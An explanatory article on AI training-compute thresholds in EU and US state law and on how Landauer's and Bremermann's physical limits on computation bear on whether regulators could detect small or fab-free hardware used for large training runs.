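# Landauer's and Bremermann's limits on computation and the enforceability of AI compute thresholds

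## What a compute threshold is and why it depends on chips

A compute threshold is an amount of arithmetic above which a law or international agreement imposes duties on an AI model's developer or forbids training the model. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, which takes a huge number of additions and multiplications for the largest models. Legislators in the European Union and several American states use the amount of arithmetic to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Developers can estimate this amount before training begins, and it tends to rise with a model's capabilities.

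A threshold counts operations, which a regulator cannot see, so the regulator has to rely on what is visible, such as chips, the buildings that hold them, and the power lines that feed them. At present, reaching a high operation count requires a lot of visible hardware, because 10^26 operations within a few months take thousands of large chips, and those chips come from a handful of factories. Physics does not require this arrangement. The known limits on computation allow machines far smaller and more efficient than today's chips, which raises the question of what would happen to compute thresholds if someone built them.

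### Operations, bits and joules

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Calculating 3.2 × 1.5 takes one FLOP. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so it performs roughly 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at full speed. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A model that took a thousand such hours to train would have a training compute of about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

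The American state thresholds of 10^26 are one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, higher than the European threshold of 10^25.

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values, such as heads or tails. Chips store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so 4-bit arithmetic is much coarser, but it needs smaller circuits and less energy. Energy is measured in joules, and lifting a 100-gram apple by one metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 600 joules a minute. A chip's energy efficiency is its speed divided by its power, measured in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s while drawing 1,000 watts achieves 10^12 FLOP/J.

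### How developers estimate training compute

The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, describes two methods in its guidelines for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. One starts from the model. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six has a simple origin. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters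 would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s and U the share of that peak they achieve in practice. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which at half of peak speed gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A single H100 at the same rate would take about 6,400 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is why training runs of that size use thousands of chips.

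A developer can use either method interchangeably, but the two are very different for an outsider because P and D describe files on the developer's computers, while N is the number of physical chips and H is on the manufacturer's data sheet. An inspector who knows N, H and how long the chips have been running can calculate an upper bound on C without the developer's help by assuming full utilisation. The inspector can do this only if someone can find the chips and count them.

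Under the guidelines, providers also count every operation equally whatever the number format. A 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one, so a company that switches to lower-precision arithmetic on the same chips will usually reach the threshold sooner. Providers include fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples they discard. They may leave out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have slightly exceeded 10^25. That uncertainty is small compared with the orders of magnitude by which hardware could change.

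### The thresholds now in law

One threshold applies across the EU, and three US states have adopted their own. The dates are in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service (updated October 2026), and a comparison of the state laws by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

| Instrument | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
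| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027, audit rules a year later |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so classifies it as posing systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (consolidated text as of July 2026). The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way whatever its compute. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under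 the AI Act*. *Article 55* also requires the provider to evaluate the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had asked for one. The Commission's own page on the obligations describes the threshold as under review. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason. The drafters therefore expected hardware to improve and provided for changing the number, but a new number would not help a regulator who could no longer find the machines.

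California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Most of its duties apply only to developers whose gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped both provisions in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, companies design and publish their own risk management and report incidents, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as the model for the New York and Illinois laws.

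Because of the revenue test, a group with exceptionally compact computers and little income would fall outside most of SB 53 even if it publicly announced its training run.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes to the text she had signed the previous December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says the act will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, with the heaviest duties on large developers. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Federal law could still override all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of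 state laws* (2026) covered one such proposal in June.

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the reporting rules also covered computing clusters with fast internal networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. This second threshold applied to the speed of the machines. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its full theoretical rate, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

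Treaty proposals go beyond reporting. Ansari describes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and colleagues, in which tamper-proof circuitry inside each chip would count operations and halt the chip at a preset total, without a report or audit first. The scheme also includes chip registries, and it depends on every relevant chip coming from a manufacturer who can be made to build in the counter.

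### Why regulators chose compute

The standard argument for regulating AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but compute requires physical objects. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute on four of its properties.

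Compute is *detectable*, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Unlike ideas, it is *excludable*, because a government can stop people from getting chips, as the United States does with export controls. It is *quantifiable*, because chips have known speeds and their operations can be added up. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a few firms dominate chip design, the fabs (factories that make chips) and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns.

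Three of the four properties depend on the present state of the chip industry. Compute is detectable because of how much energy and space an operation takes today. It is excludable because chips are hard to make and hard to hide in bulk, and its supply is concentrated because modern fabs are extremely difficult to build. Only quantifiability rests on arithmetic rather than on the industry, and even then a regulator needs access to the machine or to honest records. Sastry and colleagues list hardware progress among the problems for their approach, and recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control.

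Ansari doubts that regulators have used much of this. Neither the EU nor the United States under the 2023 order set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report, and the United Kingdom relies on voluntary cooperation. On Ansari's account, the present system therefore depends on developers' declarations. A false declaration would be difficult to hide, because a company that wanted to conceal a run of 10^26 operations would have to conceal a large industrial site and the purchase of everything in it.

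### What better hardware would and would not change

Arguments about thresholds and hardware often conflate three claims: that the threshold stays well defined, that it still identifies the dangerous models, and that someone can detect a breach. Each claim can be false independently of the others, and for different reasons.

Whether a threshold is well defined depends little on the size of the machine. Under Article 51, 10^26 multiplications in a hall full of chips have the same legal effect as 10^26 in a device the size of a sugar cube. An analogue device that multiplies by passing a current through a resistor would be a harder case, because it uses no floating-point format and a lawyer would have to decide what counts as one operation. But the formula 6 × P × D would usually give the count, since it measures the arithmetic the model requires, whatever hardware performs it.

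How well a threshold identifies dangerous models depends mainly on algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later on the same hardware. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also keep a capable model below a threshold, because the Commission lets providers leave the large model's training out of the total. For reasons like these, the paper recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination, and updating it.

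Cheaper hardware does affect this second claim, but less directly. One merit of a threshold, according to the article, is that it spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford training runs that cost millions of dollars. If efficient hardware made 10^26 operations cheap, the threshold would cover many more developers, most of them probably harmless. A regulator could raise the threshold in response, but that would also exempt models as capable as those the law now covers.

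Shrinking hardware most directly threatens the claim that violations can be detected. A developer who reports honestly can still fill in either formula. But an outsider's estimate of C starts from N, the number of machines, and if a developer hides them, someone has to find them before they can be counted. A threshold could therefore remain precise and well aimed but become unenforceable against the developers most inclined to break it.

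### Smaller chips, and hardware made without fabs

How much harder detection becomes depends on where the hardware comes from. Rearranging the machine formula gives the number of chips a run needs: N = C / (L × H × U). A faster chip raises H and so lowers N. The Commission's worked examples list peak speeds of about 300 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's older A100 and 989 trillion for the H100, so the same run in the same time takes less than a third as many H100s. Another thousandfold improvement in speed per chip would cut a 10^26 run from 6,400 chip-years to about six, which a rack of chips could finish in weeks.

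Such fast chips would make detection by size and power draw much harder, but they would leave the supply chain intact. Each chip would still come from a known factory, where an inspector could count it and the maker could give it a serial number or build in a meter. A government could lower the number of chips that triggers registration from thousands to a handful. The method would be the same, though the work would be more intrusive and a single smuggled box would matter far more than it does now. The method would also depend on the number of fabs staying small, and Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practicable is already narrowing.

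Hardware made without fabs could be harder to control. Researchers have proposed molecular computers, whose working parts would be single molecules or atomically precise structures. Some of these would be made by chemical synthesis or self-assembly instead of lithography. Nobody has built one that could train a language model. If someone did, there might be no factory to inspect and no lithography machine to withhold, and only the makers might know how many existed. If the ingredients were also common chemicals and the method were published, people could copy the hardware much as they copy data and algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues contrasted with hardware.

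A computer's size and its origin are separate matters, though talk of "tiny computers" tends to conflate them. A registry could easily track a very small, powerful chip made in a fab. A molecular computer made in an unregistered laboratory could fill a room and be easier to spot from outside, but there would be no sales record leading to it and no manufacturer to question.

Smaller hardware made by either route still needs energy to run. A conventional computation discards information as it proceeds, and any machine that discards information must give off heat, whether it was made in a chip factory or a laboratory flask. If hardware is made without a factory or records, that heat might be one of the few signs an inspector could look for. How faint it could become depends on the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

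## Landauer's limit: the least energy needed to erase a bit

Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat. This minimum is called Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it at IBM in 1961. At this limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The limit applies only to operations that discard information. The heat a compact computer must give off therefore depends on how many bits it discards and how close to the minimum a working machine can get.

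### Deriving the limit from a one-bit memory

Suppose a memory consists of one particle that can rest in either of two valleys separated by a ridge. The bit is 0 when the particle is in the left valley and 1 when it is in the right. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the same valley, say the right one, no matter where it started.

The derivation uses entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in. If W arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

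1. Before the erasure the particle may be in either valley. Every arrangement that reads 0 has a counterpart that reads 1, so the erasure halves the number of possible arrangements, from W to W/2.
2. The entropy of the memory falls by k ln W − k ln (W/2) = k ln 2.
3. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall. The entropy of the surroundings must therefore rise by at least k ln 2.
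4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q. So Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT is 4.14 × 10^-21 joules. Multiplying by ln 2 (0.693) gives Landauer's limit, 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. Some papers quote the limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.

A calculation with a one-molecule gas gives the same result. In 1929 Leo Szilard imagined a cylinder containing a single molecule, with a partition that traps it in the left or right half. *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (Norton 2025) describes a simple way to erase the bit stored in the molecule's position, by removing the partition and then slowly pushing the molecule into the left half with a piston. A one-molecule gas in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the cylinder as heat.

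A cleverer mechanism could not avoid this limit, because the basic laws of motion also run backwards. The final state of the whole system must differ depending on whether the old bit was a 0 or a 1, or running that state in reverse could not recover the old value. According to *Back to the Future* (Frank 2018), the machine pushes this difference into its surroundings, where it becomes random motion, which is heat.

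Cooling the machine lowers T and therefore the limit, but Demaine, Lynch and colleagues (2016) point out in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* that even liquid nitrogen reduces it by less than a factor of five. The saving also disappears when the refrigerator's energy use is included. An ideal refrigerator that pumps heat from 75 kelvin into a room at 300 kelvin gives off four times the heat it removes, so the total is the same as at room temperature.

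### What Landauer claimed in 1961

Engineers in the 1950s tended to assume that every logical step dissipated about kT of energy. A signal needs roughly that much energy to stand out from thermal noise, and Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, recalled how casually people went from there to supposing that each step uses the energy up. Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, attributes the belief to the physicists John von Neumann, Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003).

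In his 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer tied the minimum energy to erasing information instead. He called an operation logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its inputs, and argued that such operations must release heat. His example was a command called RESTORE TO ONE, applied to the particle in two valleys. If an operator knows the particle is in the 0 valley, they can push it over the ridge and recover the energy on its way down. If it is already in the 1 valley, they do nothing. Neither case has to release heat. But a computer's circuits apply the same push whatever the data, and no single frictionless push leaves the particle at rest in the same valley from both starting points. Friction makes this possible, but it releases heat.

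The paper also made the stronger claim that useful computers need irreversible operations. Landauer knew that a machine could avoid erasing by saving its intermediate results, but he thought that it would fill up with unwanted data and that preparing its blank memory would require as much erasure as this method avoided. He had abandoned the claim by 1991, when he wrote in *Information is Physical* that a computing step has no minimum energy requirement.

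### An operation that forgets and one that does not

AND is one of the most common operations in a processor. It takes two bits, p and q, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The Toffoli gate takes p, q and a third bit. It leaves p and q unchanged and flips the third bit if p and q are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding p AND q.

| p | q | Output of AND | Output of the Toffoli gate, third bit starting at 0 |
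|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible input combinations. If all four are equally likely, the output is 0 three quarters of the time, and each 0 loses log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of information about the inputs. The average loss is 1.19 bits, so a circuit that keeps only the output must release at least 0.82 kT, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules. Landauer calculated the same loss for a small machine but printed it as 1.18 kT, although 1.18 is the loss in bits. Demaine and colleagues use a simpler count, in which going from four possible inputs to two possible outputs loses one bit.

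The Toffoli gate loses no information. Its eight possible inputs, four of which are in the table, all give different outputs, and applying the gate a second time restores the inputs. Landauer's limit therefore sets no minimum energy for the gate, even though it computes the same AND. Landauer described this gate in 1961, but he objected that every AND needs a fresh 0 for the third bit and leaves p and q behind, so a long program needs an enormous supply of blank memory.

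### Bennett's way of clearing up

Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to get the blank memory back. His machine runs the program forwards, recording at each step whatever it would otherwise have thrown away. It then copies the answer onto blank memory, which is reversible because the copy can be undone by comparing it with the original. Finally it runs the program backwards, using the record to undo each step, until the memory that held the record is blank again and only the input and the copied answer remain. The machine does all this without erasing any information. Bennett proved that this works for any program that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run.

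The method takes about twice as many steps as the original program. The extra memory is a bigger drawback, because a program of n steps needs n records. Bennett reduced the extra memory by splitting the program into segments, clearing up the records after each one, and keeping only a snapshot of the machine's memory between segments. If the program uses s cells of memory, the extra storage falls to about 2√(ns). For 10^12 steps on a million cells, that is 2 × 10^9 cells instead of 10^12. However, the machine must carry out every original step four times, twice forwards and twice backwards.

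Speed is the other cost. Bennett's proposed hardware was a chain of chemical reactions in which random thermal motion carries the computation forwards and backwards, and a small driving force makes it drift forwards. If each step releases energy ε, less than kT, then

speed = maximum speed × ε / kT

A machine that releases 0.01 kT per step thus runs at a hundredth of its maximum speed. A hundred such machines working on separate parts of the problem would do as much work per second as one machine releasing kT per step, and would release a hundredth of the heat. Reversible computing could therefore make a hidden computer much cooler, but only by making it larger.

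Bennett applied the same model to an ordinary, irreversible program and derived Landauer's limit in a different way. When thermal motion carries such a machine backwards, it reaches states with several possible predecessors and can move into the wrong one. To keep the machine moving forwards, each step has to release more than kT ln m of energy, where m is the average number of possible predecessors. For a typical program m is about two, which gives a minimum of about kT ln 2, Landauer's limit.

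In living cells, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA works somewhat like this, using single molecules and a reversible process. Bennett nevertheless estimated that the genetic apparatus as a whole releases 5 to 50 kT per step, well above what it could release if it ran more slowly, presumably because cells need the speed.

### Why a reliable switch needs much more

Landauer's limit is the energy needed for an erasure carried out infinitely slowly, and it doesn't include any energy for preventing errors. Thermal motion can easily reverse an operation that releases only a little energy. In Landauer's model, a switch works by lowering one valley below the other until the particle settles there. If the drop releases energy E, the chance of finding the particle in the wrong valley afterwards is about e^(−E/kT). The table uses this relation to show the energy needed for a given error rate at 300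 kelvin.

| Chance of error per switch | Energy released | Joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 kT | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 10 |
| 1 in 10^9 | 21 kT | 8.6 × 10^-20 | 30 |
| 1 in 10^15 | 35 kT | 1.4 × 10^-19 | 50 |
| 1 in 10^26 | 60 kT | 2.5 × 10^-19 | 86 |

The last row would allow about one error per training run at the American state threshold if each FLOP took a single switch. Each FLOP takes many, so the energy required is a little higher. Training can probably tolerate some wrong digits, but an error in an instruction or a memory address can ruin a run. These energies are also underestimates. Landauer showed that in such a device this kind of error is always less frequent than at least one of two others: switches that do not have time to finish, and stored bits that decay while waiting.

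Higher speed also increases energy use, because a steeper drop moves the particle sooner but releases more energy. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) lists speed, holding stored bits steady and keeping signals uniform among the reasons that electronic computers use far more than kT. Losing energy at each switch keeps signals uniform by removing small differences between one 1 and another, which are left over from earlier steps and would otherwise build up.

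A machine could use low-energy, unreliable switches and correct their errors, but this would not avoid the energy requirements in the table. Repairing a bit means erasing the wrong value, and the spare copies need energy too. If a designer triples every switch and takes a majority vote, three switches with an error rate of 1 in 10^9 each use 62 kT in total, not counting the vote, and the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10^18. A single switch reaches the same reliability with 40 kT. Landauer similarly observed that enlarging each memory element slightly is better than adding redundancy. More elaborate codes would do better than a majority vote, but they would also need more circuitry to decode them.

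A stored bit needs a high energy barrier to protect it, but a machine that raises and lowers the barrier slowly could in principle recover most of the energy, so a reliable switch may not have to waste tens of kT. Conventional circuits discard that energy every time they switch, which makes tens of kT a reasonable minimum for a computer that works roughly as present ones do.

### From erased bits to FLOP

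Comparing the limit with a compute threshold requires an estimate of how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a rough figure of ten for 8-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses at least eight bits, and Forethought allows a little more for intermediate results. At about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, this puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Forethought estimates that hardware at the time of writing achieved around 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves room for about a three-million-fold improvement.

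Ten erasures per operation is very low for a conventional circuit. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 AND gates to form the partial products and about 50 small adders to sum them, each with around five gates. If each gate erases about one bit, the multiplication erases about 300 bits. The chip then adds the product to a running total, usually in a wider format, and overwrites several registers. A thousand erasures per operation seems a fair guess for a lean design, and ten thousand is plausible if the count includes moving data around the chip.

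| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | FLOP/J at Landauer's limit | Improvement on 10^13 FLOP/J | FLOP/J at 60 kT per erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 3,000,000 times | 4 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10^17 | 30,000 times | 4 × 10^15 |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10^16 | 3,000 times | 4 × 10^14 |

The final column assumes that each erasure uses as much energy as a very reliable switch. If so, a machine that erases a thousand bits per operation could improve on the 2025 figure by a factor of about 400. This is close to the factor of 200 that Forethought quotes from the research group Epoch AI for the improvement still possible with present chip technology. The three-million-fold improvement requires a circuit that erases almost nothing beyond its inputs and works at the thermodynamic minimum. That figure can fairly be called "the physical limit", but a forecast for irreversible hardware should start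 several orders of magnitude lower.

Other estimates of the number of erasures vary even more. Demaine and colleagues considered two extremes for an Intel server processor with 4.3 billion transistors. If each computation erases only the 64-bit register it overwrites, processors improving at the historical rate would take 59 years from 2016 to reach Landauer's limit. If every transistor discards a bit in each computation, they would take less than 18 years. The two assumptions differ by a factor of nearly 70 million, and the researchers say only that the truth is probably somewhere in between.

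Ten is not a strict minimum either, since a machine can be partly reversible. Demaine and colleagues redesigned a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The method relies on a close relative of matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in training a language model. The usual version erases bits at every elementary step, while theirs erases them only for each entry in the resulting table, without using significantly more memory. For a table with a thousand rows, this cuts erasures by a factor of roughly a thousand. Ordinary matrix multiplication might allow something similar, because subtraction can undo a running sum. Floating-point arithmetic would make this harder because it rounds almost every result, which discards bits.

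### Objections to the proofs

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for more than two decades that the theory behind Landauer's limit is unsound. One of his objections is that the limit is used in a circular argument about Maxwell's demon. The demon is an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Bennett argued that the demon fails because it must eventually erase its memory of the molecules, which uses at least as much energy as the demon gained. Norton (2013) replies in *All Shook Up* that the usual proofs of Landauer's limit assume the second law, so the limit cannot be used to defend that law.

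Bennett accepted in 2003 that this objection had some merit, but defended the principle as useful for teaching where computation must dissipate energy. Bub (2002), in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*, defended the substance of the principle against Norton and his collaborator John Earman, arguing that destroying information must dissipate a minimum amount of energy, while acquiring it need not. The circularity doesn't matter for estimating a computer's heat, because anyone who accepts the second law can use its consequences. A machine that beat Landauer's limit by breaking the second law would undermine AI regulation, but its other effects would be much larger.

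Another objection is that a stored bit is not random. The derivation treats the particle as if it might be in either valley, but a memory that holds a 1 stays in that state, and our ignorance of the value is not a physical property of the device. *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) also argues this, and says the two camps had stopped talking to each other. Bennett replies that erasing a known bit still releases kT ln 2 of heat if the machine uses a procedure that would work on either value, and that the entropy of the data does not fall to compensate. Frank and Shukla (2021), in *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing*, prefer to state the principle in terms of correlations. A computed bit is correlated with the data it came from, and erasing it on its own permanently destroys that correlation. They add that the limit applies even if the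 inside of the computer is not in thermal equilibrium, as long as the heat has somewhere outside to go.

Norton, the limit's best-known critic, recently arrived at the same minimum as Landauer for erasing a bit completely. He defines "strong erasure" as a single procedure that works on either value and leaves no trace of the old value in the surroundings. Without using any concept of information, he finds that strong erasure of a symmetrical memory must release at least kT ln 2, whichever value it held. "Weak erasure", which may leave a trace, has no such minimum, but then the data has only moved somewhere else.

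The dispute with the largest practical consequences concerns fluctuations, the random jostling that also causes switching errors. Norton argues that on the scale of molecules every step tends to undo itself, and that a machine can make progress only by creating entropy. For success to be r times as likely as reversal, a step must create at least k ln r of entropy. Odds of 20 to 1 therefore require about 3k of entropy, or 3kT of heat, which is more than four times Landauer's limit. The total depends on the number of steps, not on whether they erase anything. In *Too Good to be True* (2025), Norton concludes that von Neumann's generation was right after all that every elementary operation dissipates about kT. He also rejects Bennett's model of a computer driven by thermal motion, because he says its wandering through possible states is like a gas expanding freely into empty space, the standard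 example of an irreversible process.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, offers the most careful reply. Wayne Myrvold, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, derives the limit from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations and without assuming that any process is perfectly reversible. For a procedure that takes two distinguishable states to one, he proves that

e^(−d₁/k) + e^(−d₂/k) ≤ 1

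where d₁ and d₂ are the average entropy created when the procedure starts from each state. If both are equal, each must be at least k ln 2. A designer can make one cheaper, but only at the expense of the other: cutting d₁ to 0.1k forces d₂ up to about 2.35k. Myrvold also argues that slow enough operation brings the average waste of a reversible process as close to zero as one likes, even though the heat released may vary wildly from one run to the next.

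Myrvold and Norton (2023) later compared their assumptions in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* and agreed that their results are compatible, because Myrvold leaves out whatever drives the machine. Something has to move the piston or vary the electric field, and the dissipation Norton derives applies to that. A complete computer includes its driving mechanism, so the joint note doesn't settle how little heat a real reversible machine could give off. But one clock can drive a great many gates at once, and since this dissipation occurs per step rather than per bit, sharing a clock might make the dissipation per gate very small.

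Most physicists who write about the subject have fewer doubts than Norton. In a letter answering one of his articles, *In response to "A Hot Mess"*, Jordan and Manikandan (2019) call the principle easy to derive and note that experiments agree with it. Frank accepts that building a computer that produces almost no entropy is extremely hard, but knows of no valid argument from fundamental physics that it is impossible.

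The argument over fluctuations changes little for a conventional computer, because Norton's formula is the same exponential that governs switching errors, and such a machine already dissipates tens of kT for reliability. It matters much more for reversible designs. If Norton is right and the dissipation cannot be shared, a reversible machine would also release tens of kT for each reliable step, and an inspector could rely on any computer releasing some minimum heat for a given amount of computation. If Myrvold and Frank are right, a builder with enough time and hardware could make a machine that releases far less.

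## Bremermann's limit and how much computing fits in a volume

Landauer's limit sets the minimum heat released by each erased bit but does not cap a machine's speed. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a computer can process at most about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram of its mass. No foreseeable machine will come near that figure. The practical limit is much lower because a computer produces heat throughout its volume but can shed it only through its surface.

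### How Bremermann got his figure

Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

1. A computer of mass m contains at most mc² of energy. For one kilogram that is 9 × 10^16 joules.
2. Suppose the machine represents each bit by the presence or absence of a small amount of energy, ΔE. Bremermann took the uncertainty relation to mean that detecting this energy takes a time of at least h/ΔE.
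3. If the machine devotes all its energy to bits, it has mc²/ΔE of them, and it can read each one ΔE/h times per second.
4. Multiplying the two gives mc²/h bits per second. ΔE cancels, so it makes no difference whether the machine has a few fast bits or many slow ones.

Dividing by the mass leaves c²/h, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Bremermann, who called the result a conjecture, rounded it up to 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He counted every bit that passes along any channel inside the machine and included the power supply in the mass.

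Bremermann wanted to show that some problems are too large for brute force. Chess has about 10^120 possible move sequences. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at his limit for ten billion years, would process fewer than 10^93 bits. He was also studying evolution, where 10,000 genes with two variants each allow about 10^3000 combinations, and he concluded that neither nature nor a supercomputer could try them all. The same reasoning applies to encryption. If testing a key took only one bit of processing, an Earth-sized computer at the limit would need about two and a half minutes to try every 256-bit key, but more than 10^71 years to try every 512-bit key.

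### The misread uncertainty relation

Bremermann's second step wrongly assumes that measuring an energy to within ΔE must take a time Δt. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calls this a fallacy and credits the physicists Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting it. They did so in 1961, a year before Bremermann published.

The relation does limit how quickly a system can change. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm worked this out in the 1940s (Deffner and Campbell, 2017, *Quantum speed limits*). In Mandelstam and Tamm's version, ΔE is the spread of energies in a quantum system, and Δt is the time the system needs to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can tell apart from the original with certainty. A bit has to make this change when it flips from 0 to 1. But the spread of energies can be infinite even when the average is finite, so the result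 sets no maximum speed for a machine with a given mass.

Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap by deriving a limit from the average energy. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, and each level acts like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The system has reached an orthogonal state when the hands, weighted by their share of the combination, cancel out. With two equally weighted hands, one stationary and one with energy 2E, the average energy is E. The hands cancel when the moving one has made half a turn, which takes πħ/(2E), where ħ is h/2π.

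To show that no other mixture is faster, let p_n be the share of the level with energy E_n, where the lowest possible energy is zero. For any angle x of zero or more,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Put x = E_n t/ħ for each level and take the average, weighted by p_n. If the hands cancel at time t, the average cosine and the average sine are both zero. What remains is 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ), or t ≥ πħ/2E. A system with average energy E can therefore make at most

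2E/πħ = 4E/h

such changes per second. Converting a whole kilogram to usable energy gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. His reasoning was faulty, but the correct argument leads to a limit of the same form that is slightly more generous.

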